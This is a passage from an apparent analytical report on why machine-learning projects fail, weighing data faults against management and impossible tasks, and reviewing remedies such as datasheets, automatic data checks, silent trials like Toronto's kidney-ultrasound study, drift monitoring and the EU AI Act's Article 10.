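| Cloudera and Harvard Business Review Analytic Services, March 2026 | Over 230 people | 7% call their data completely ready for AI |

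The first two surveys are the most reliable, because they ask about events that a company would know about. S&P Global also found that the average organisation dropped 46% of its trial projects before production, so both surveys suggest that roughly half of AI projects never reach production. This is probably the best figure available, but it is a poor measure of failure, because companies run trials to find out what works, and stopping a bad one early is a good result. By this measure, Amsterdam's welfare model would count as a failure, while Epic's first sepsis model, which ran in hundreds of hospitals, would count as a success.

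The failure rate in a single study can vary widely with the definition of failure. PC Gamer's *Research suggests AI infrastructure projects are worth the investment less than 30%* describes Gartner research in which one in five AI projects in IT operations failed outright, but fewer than 30% were worth the money. More than half were somewhere in between, so the failure rate is 20% or over 70%, depending on whether those projects count as failures. Many companies could not say which group their own projects belonged to. In a 2026 Adobe survey of 3,000 executives, only 44% had a system for measuring what generative AI achieved.

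Informatica and Cloudera both sell data management products, and the heads of data who answered Informatica's survey have their own reasons to think data matters. Their answers are good evidence that companies are unhappy with their data, but weak evidence that data makes projects fail, since neither figure comes from comparing failed projects with successful ones. Assuming the two surveys describe similar companies with similar numbers of projects, the 7% of companies with completely ready data would account for only about 15% of the projects in production, even if all their projects were among the 48% that got there. Most of the models in use must have come from companies whose data was not completely ready.

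Pertama Partners did make a comparison, and the gap between 54% and 12% is large. But Pertama is a consultancy that may have based its figures partly on its own clients, and projects whose sponsors cannot state a goal may also fail for other reasons.

The causes people name tend to match what they sell. Sengupta blames data scientists for chasing accuracy instead of profit, and data companies blame data. KDnuggets' *Survey* blames managers and data staff for failing to plan together, and recommends its writer's own book on how to do it. Any of them might have gone into their business because they already believed their explanation, but a reader cannot combine their surveys as if they were independent.

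### What RAND's interviewees said

RAND's interviews are better evidence on causes than any of these surveys, because the researchers had no product to sell and asked people to explain what had happened. They spoke to 65 data scientists and engineers from industry and universities, each with at least five years' experience.

The researchers concluded that the most common reason for failure was that people misunderstood or miscommunicated what the project was for. ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure?* gives one of their examples. Managers ask for an algorithm to set the price of a product. They want the price that earns the most profit, but the data team builds an algorithm that finds the price that sells the most units.

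*AI Apocalypse* puts data second among the causes of failure. Companies often have plenty of records but collected them for another purpose. An online shop may have logged which links customers clicked but not what else was on the screen, so nobody can tell what else they could have clicked. The other three causes are a preference for the latest technology over solving the problem, too little investment in infrastructure, and tasks too hard for current AI. As an example of the first, one interviewee described teams told to apply AI to datasets whose patterns a few if-then rules would have captured.

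Gradient Flow's *The Reality Check* notes that most of RAND's interviewees were engineers without management duties, so RAND's results may overstate how much leaders are to blame. The findings also depend on the questions asked. Sambasivan and colleagues asked about data, and 92% of their interviewees described a data cascade, whereas RAND asked about failure and its interviewees talked mostly about leadership.

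The two studies also overlap more than their conclusions suggest. RAND's researchers found that many leaders are unprepared for the time and cost of acquiring, cleaning and exploring data, and classed this as a leadership problem. Sambasivan and colleagues would have called much of the same behaviour a cause of data cascades.

### Evidence from people who run the models

Two recent academic studies asked narrower questions. Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, surveyed 91 practitioners in 11 countries, of whom 70% had met problems in a running system. They sorted the problems people described:

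| Problem | Share |
|---|---|
| Poor model performance | 38% |
| Slow responses | 25% |
| Infrastructure | 14% |
| Security and privacy | 11% |
| Unfairness | 8% |
| Inconsistent output | 3% |
| Accessibility | 1% |

Data faults belong mainly in two of these groups, poor performance and unfairness. Practitioners attributed poor performance to distribution shift, bad data and unusual cases, and sometimes to an unreliable outside model. They attributed unfairness partly to unbalanced training data. Together the two groups make up 46% of the problems, including some that did not come from data. Most of the other problems were ordinary engineering trouble, such as servers that could not cope with a sales rush.

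But these are only the problems that people noticed, and a bad proxy label is harder to notice than a slow server. Among respondents who monitored their systems, 75% had seen problems, compared with about 48% of those who did not monitor them. Some people probably started monitoring because they had problems, but the gap also suggests that others were missing them. The 48% is rough because only about 20 respondents did not monitor their systems.

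Shome, Cruz and colleagues (2026), in *It Comes in Notebooks*, interviewed 13 practitioners in Europe about turning a prototype into a product. All of them started in a notebook, a document where a programmer runs code a piece at a time and sees each result on the page. A person working this way constantly checks the data without planning to, because an odd column or a missing value shows up on screen. Once the code runs by itself, nobody is watching the results, so the team must build automatic versions of the checks it used to make by eye. Shome and colleagues call this work "oversight debt".

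They list 23 changes that teams make at this stage. About a third deal mainly with data, such as tests for missing values or for drift. The others range from splitting code into reusable parts to rewriting a model to fit the company's existing software. One team had to rebuild a model from an academic paper in a different programming framework before using it.

One interviewee described a near miss in which developers changed a database query without telling the operations team, to save time on coordination. Nothing crashed, but the change made the data wrong, and the error fed into business decisions. The interviewee thought it could have cost close to millions of euros. Shome and colleagues discuss the case under communication between teams, though it could equally be counted as a data fault.

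### Three rival explanations

Some critics think that starting with the data wrongly takes for granted that the system could work. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, argue that people who debate the ethics of AI too readily assume that the products work. They group failures into impossible tasks, engineering mistakes, problems after deployment, and false or exaggerated claims about what a system can do. Failures on impossible tasks are the hardest to explain by bad data. If a company sells software that is supposed to recognise criminals by their faces, there is no correct label to collect, and searching for better data only delays the decision to stop.

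This fits the civil war forecasts, which were never as accurate as reported. It fits the other cases less well, because tasks such as grading retinal photographs and predicting sepsis turned out to be possible.

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan (2023) object to using machine learning to predict what will happen to people and then making decisions about them based on those predictions. (Kapoor and Narayanan also wrote the leakage study.) Some of the flaws they list are data problems, including poor proxies and training data that don't match the people the model will judge. Others would remain even with perfect data. Knowing who is likely to default does not tell a lender whether a smaller loan would have prevented it. People also change their behaviour to suit the model, and life outcomes may be hard to predict from any data. In one contest, 160 teams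 used years of detailed survey records to predict how children's lives and families would turn out, and the best entries barely beat a simple model with four inputs.

A weak prediction can still be useful to an institution. In the first table of this report, the 240 flagged borrowers defaulted at a rate of 50% and the others at about 11%. That difference is very useful to a lender, but much less so to the 120 flagged people who would have repaid. Whether the model is acceptable depends on how much it matters to refuse those people loans, and on whether a loan officer would do better.

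The third explanation is management. Most of RAND's interviewees support it, as does a rare long-term observational study. Arvind Karunakaran and two colleagues observed software developers at a multinational fashion company from 2019 to 2023. According to Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, Karunakaran thinks the trouble starts in the earliest contact between developers and other staff. The study covers only one company, but watching projects as they happen avoids the faulty memories and excuses that affect interviews.

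Cases where the same model does well in one setting and badly in another also support this view, because the training data cannot explain the difference. A lawyer told Challapally and colleagues that her firm had paid $50,000 for a contract analysis tool, but she kept using ChatGPT, which the seller said ran on the same technology. At Penda's clinics, staff began to act on alerts from a tool they already had after they received coaching and the software got faster.

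### What counts as a data cause

People who see data as the main cause of failure respond to the management explanation by arguing that a misunderstood problem often reaches the model as a wrong label or a wrong sample. For example, hospitals that wanted to find sick patients got a model trained with costs as the label. Somebody failed to think through the goal, and that mistake affected the model through the choice of label.

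Sometimes that is right, and sometimes the data are blameless. Take RAND's pricing example with invented numbers, for a product that costs $6 to make:

| Price | Units sold | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| $8 | 500 | $1,000 |
| $10 | 400 | $1,600 |
| $12 | 250 | $1,500 |

If a model predicts the middle column perfectly, a team trying to maximise sales will recommend $8, and the managers will make $600 less than they would at the best price. The records are accurate and the label is sensible. To arrive at $10 with the same model, the team only needs to multiply predicted sales by the profit on each unit.

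In an example of Sengupta's, the problem also starts with the wrong goal but then spreads to the data. A company judges a model by the share of its recommended sales prospects who buy, so the model learns to recommend only near-certain buyers. If the company then retrains it on those customers alone, the pool shrinks each time. Correcting the goal would no longer be enough, because the records now leave out everyone the model passed over.

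If "data" covers everything that reaches a model through its examples, nearly any failure can be blamed on it, and no failure could count as evidence against that explanation. "Leadership" has the same problem, because a manager could always have decided differently. A narrower test is to ask what change would have fixed the project if everything else had stayed the same. Obermeyer and colleagues ran almost exactly this test on the hospital cost model. They kept the inputs and changed the label, and the model selected a sicker group of patients. Better data would not have helped the pricing team or fixed the slow uploads in Thai clinics.

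The test can identify more than one cause. In the near miss with the database query, either a message to the operations team or an automatic check on the data would have prevented the error. Suppose that among 100 failed projects, only better data would have saved 30, only better management would have saved another 40, and either one would have saved the remaining 30. Data would then be to blame for 30% or 60% of the failures, and management for 40% or 70%, depending on whether the overlap is included. None of the surveys or interview studies above sorted failed projects in this way, so they don't provide even rough estimates of the real percentages.

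## Which remedies have been tried, and what they achieved

Teams can look for data faults at every stage of a project, but researchers have measured the effect of only a few methods. The best evidence is about silent trials and retraining. Researchers have published much more advice on written documentation and automatic checks than measurements of how well they work.

### Documenting the data

The remedy that takes the least effort is to document the dataset. Gebru and colleagues proposed the best-known format, the datasheet, in *Datasheets for Datasets*. Yalta and Yalta (2026), in *Smart Data Portfolios*, summarise a datasheet as covering the data's origin, contents, collection method and suitable uses.

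Datasheets help most when the people using the data never met the people who collected it. The COVID-19 teams would have learned from a line giving the patients' ages that some of their comparison X-rays came from small children. But a datasheet would not have prevented the hospital cost model's failure, even if it had described the cost records perfectly.

*Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* found that teams usually filled in datasheets after the work was done, and that the sheets soon went out of date. For the paper, researchers at the University of Amsterdam interviewed 14 people in the EU between April and December 2025, ten in data jobs and four in legal or compliance jobs. Notes in code repositories, notebooks and internal wikis contradicted each other, which people tended to notice during an audit. Two interviewees said AI assistants could summarise code but could not keep documentation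 up to date as a system changed.

Seedat and colleagues also saw that datasheets are written after the fact, so they designed DC-Check for teams to work through before building a model. They applied it to two real projects as worked examples, which show that a team can answer the questions but not that doing so improves its model. The evidence of benefit is mostly anecdotal, like the aquaculture team's note about lunch breaks.

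### Checking data as they arrive

Tools such as Great Expectations and Deequ let a team write rules in code and run them on every new batch of data. A rule might require that income is never blank, or that every image is a JPEG file. If a batch breaks a rule, the software can block it or alert someone.

These rules catch faults that show up in the data. A minimum length would have caught the Indian doctors' shortened recordings on the first day. But the rules miss wrong values that look plausible. Suppose a lender's rule accepts any yearly income between $5,000 and $1 million, and a new web form starts asking for monthly income by mistake. The rule catches the error when someone who earns $48,000 a year enters $4,000, but it accepts the $10,000 entered by someone who earns $120,000, and the model then uses an income that is far too low.

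Automatic checks also require someone who knows which rules to write. A data scientist in health care told the Amsterdam researchers that the teams who prepare the data "don't always know what actually matters for the model." Several interviewees had built their own checking tools because the commercial ones were too rigid for their field, but smaller companies can seldom afford to do so. *Detective Work* describes automatic checks as standard practice, but neither it nor the survey by Naveed and colleagues measured how many failures they prevent.

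### Finding wrong labels

Software can also search for likely label errors. Northcutt and colleagues used it on well-known test sets, and about half of the labels it flagged were wrong. At that rate, if a tool flags 600 of 10,000 labels, people can correct about 300 errors by checking only those 600. Deleting all 600 instead would also remove about 300 correctly labeled examples, many of them the unusual cases that a model most needs to see.

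Seedat and colleagues point out that most methods that use a model to find suspect labels give results that depend on which model is used, even among models that perform similarly. A team that used a different model might therefore check different labels.

Correcting labels improves models, as the text-to-SQL researchers found. Their result measures the value of correct labels, regardless of how a team finds the errors. Using a model to search for label errors does little when the errors are consistent. For example, a model trained on hospital costs would not flag cost as the wrong label.

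### Testing on local records

Before a hospital starts using a model from elsewhere, it can run the model on its own past records and compare the predictions with what happened. This local external validation can reveal differences between the builder's patients and the hospital's own, and it lets the hospital choose its own cut-off. Epic's newer sepsis model needed very different cut-offs at different health systems, so a cut-off taken from another health system can be badly wrong.

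El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, reviewed 18 studies of medical AI after development, several of which found faults. Zech and colleagues showed that a model got worse when it moved between hospital systems, and that its apparent skill partly reflected which hospital an image came from and how common the disease was there. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied a model that ranked patients well but had an unreliable cut-off.

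The main work is establishing the correct answers for enough cases. To estimate a sensitivity of 80% to within ten percentage points, a hospital needs about 60 confirmed cases. If 7% of its patients have the disease, staff have to check nearly 900 records to find them.

Stored records can be cleaner than live ones, as in Google's archive test in Thailand, which left out the unreadable pictures. If the hospital's records have the same bad label as the model builder's, the model will pass a test on them.

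### Silent trials

In a silent trial, a model runs on live cases, but the people making decisions do not see its output. This tests the model on the data it would receive in everyday use, and its errors harm no one.

Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) describe the clearest example in *The silent trial*. Their team at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto had built a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants' kidneys would need surgery for hydronephrosis, a swelling that sometimes clears up by itself. Doctors normally follow these children with repeated ultrasounds over several years, and some children also have painful tests that involve radiation. From August to December 2020, a separate research team recorded the model's predictions for new patients while the doctors worked as usual.

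| Test | Kidney scans | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random fifth of the original scans | About 330 | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial | 523 | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| Same scans, after a change of file format | 523 | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Second silent trial, after retraining | 711 | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

In the first silent trial the model flagged every kidney. The team suspected that the patients had changed, since the new ones were younger (35 weeks on average, against 61) and more of their obstructed kidneys were on the right. But giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The file format caused most of the problem. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and when the team saved the new images as JPEGs before running the model, the AUROC rose to 0.85. The team had no automatic check on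 file types, which would have found the mismatch quickly.

The 0.85 is a little high, because the team looked for the fix using those same scans. In the second trial, which is a fairer test, the model caught about 73 of the 75 obstructed kidneys but wrongly flagged about 293 of the other 636, so four in five flags were wrong. It could still be useful, because it cleared more than half of the kidneys that did not need surgery. The label in all these tests was whether surgeons had operated, so the trial could not have shown whether surgeons tended to operate too often or too late.

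Other evidence on silent trials is thinner. El Arab and colleagues include a study by Schinkel and colleagues, who monitored a model in real time without showing doctors its output and found that its performance stayed stable. They also cite a 2026 review by Tikhomirov and colleagues, which found that researchers use widely varying names and reporting methods for silent trials, and that health care has no formal guidance on running them. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, argue for more local evaluation through CANAIRI, a collaboration on trials of medical AI.

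A silent trial cannot test what people do with a model's advice, because they never see it. A silent trial of the Thai system would have shown how many pictures it rejected, but not that nurses had no time to retake them. To find out whether patients do better, researchers need a trial in which doctors use the model, ideally a randomised one. *AI as an intervention* notes that such trials are expensive and recommends running silent trials first to learn how a model behaves.

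### Watching for drift

Owners can monitor a model once it is in use. In the survey by Naveed and colleagues, 77% of practitioners said they monitored their systems. An earlier survey of 188 people, which they cite, found that most models in use had no monitoring. People who agree to answer a survey about monitoring probably do more of it than average.

Many teams test for drift, meaning changes in the data's distribution over time. One common measure, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. In a hypothetical lender's training data, for example, 30% of borrowers had low incomes, 50% middle and 20% high. To calculate the statistic, the lender compares the share of new borrowers at or below each income level with the share in the training data.

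| | Training data | Month A | Month B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Low or middle income | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Largest gap from training data | | 10 points | 0 points |
| Alarm (gap above 4.3 points) | | Yes | No |
| Default rate the model predicts | 20% | 21% | 20% |
| Actual default rate | 20% | 21% | 28% |

The alarm threshold is 1.36 divided by the square root of 1,000, or 4.3 percentage points. If nothing has changed, chance alone will produce a larger gap in at most about one month in 20.

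In month A, the lender has advertised in poorer districts, and the statistic raises an alarm. But people at each income level default as often as before, and the model correctly predicts the higher total number of defaults, so the alarm is false for the lender's purposes. In month B, rents have risen and every group defaults 40% more often. The incomes on the application forms haven't changed, so the statistic is zero, and the lender has 80 more defaults than the model predicted. This is concept shift, which no test of the inputs alone can detect. Missed first payments would give the lender a rough warning long before the year's defaults are known.

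More tests bring more false alarms. A lender that tests 20 features this way could get about one alarm a month by chance. With 100,000 loans a month, the threshold falls below half a point, so trivial changes will trigger an alarm. Respondents to a survey by Naveed and colleagues complained that alerts were noisy and thresholds were hard to choose. About 40% of respondents said that finding and fixing a problem took them from three days to more than a week.

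Overall scores can also miss problems. El Arab and colleagues describe one study in which a model's probabilities became less accurate while it still ranked patients about as well as before, and another in which the patient data changed in medically important ways without any marked drop in overall performance. Checking more than the overall score helps. One radiology study, for example, traced differences in false alarms to the make of the scanner and to flaws in the images.

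The usual response to drift is to retrain the model, which brought a modest gain on Rahman and Tabassum's loan data. But retraining can make a model worse if people have been acting on its predictions. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 80 of whom would get worse without treatment, and treatment prevents 50 of those 80 cases. The records will show that only 30 flagged patients got worse, so the model's precision will seem to have fallen from 80% to 30%. A new model trained on those records would learn that such patients are fairly safe. Kim and colleagues, as reported by El Arab and colleagues, found this effect and also found that monitoring that accounts for it could avoid harmful retraining.

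### What European law will require

The EU's AI Act turns some of this advice into law for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 10 of the Act requires training and test data to be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors", and to suit the place and setting where people will use the system. Developers must manage how they collect, label and clean data, keep track of where it came from, and look for gaps in it. They must also look for biases that could harm people's health, safety or rights, especially where a system's output affects its future input. For systems that do not learn from data, these rules cover only the test data.

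These rules do not apply yet, so nobody can measure whether Article 10 improves data. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already under EU safety law. The regulation attributes the delay to late technical standards, late appointment of national authorities and the extra cost of going ahead without them. Systems on the market before the date that applies to them can generally stay there without meeting the new requirements until their design changes significantly.

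The Amsterdam interviews, held while the earlier deadline still stood, suggest that many companies would have struggled to meet it. No interviewee's organisation had a unified set of bias-testing tools that would satisfy Article 10. Teams wrote one-off scripts instead. One data scientist at a bank spent weeks each year on a 200-page report explaining the technical work in plain language. An engineer said the team could show an auditor what it had tested last month, but not what had happened at every step.

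Responsibility was unclear as well. At one company the data team thought the legal team was reviewing its procedures, while the legal team thought the data team had them under control. A compliance specialist said that some teams treated legal approval as a single hurdle and felt free to do as they liked until the next big review. When a model did badly for one group of people after launch, fixing it meant collecting more data or redesigning the inputs, but managers often wanted to keep the model running. These accounts come from 14 people, mostly at large companies, and the researchers could not inspect the systems.

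The 2026 regulation lets more organisations use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to look for bias, provided that no other data would do and that they delete the data afterwards. This removes one obstacle, since a team can hardly check for bias without such records. Amsterdam could find its model's bias because it had the applicants' nationalities on file.

Guidance on choosing data that comply with the law is still mostly theoretical. Yalta and Yalta propose treating types of data like investments, each with an expected benefit to the model and a risk from bias, privacy problems or poor records. Regulators would cap the total risk, and a company would pick the best mix within the cap. They illustrate the idea with telecommunications services but do not test it on a working system.

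### When the question is wrong

Critics of checklists worry that a team can complete every item and still build something that should not exist. Article 10 does require developers to state their assumptions about "the information that the data are supposed to measure and represent." But the developers of the hospital cost model could have answered that cost represents medical need, and many reviewers would have accepted it. Kapoor and Narayanan's info sheets for leakage have a similar weakness.

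Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault by comparing the model's scores with a second measure of need, the number of chronic conditions. Requiring developers to run such a comparison would catch more faults than requiring them to state an assumption, but it would take more work, and someone would have to choose the second measure.

Better documentation might have helped the members of Amsterdam's Participation Council argue their case, but it would not have answered their objection, which was to the project itself. The decision to go ahead belonged to the city, and none of the several approvals it had collected gave the council the power to stop the project.
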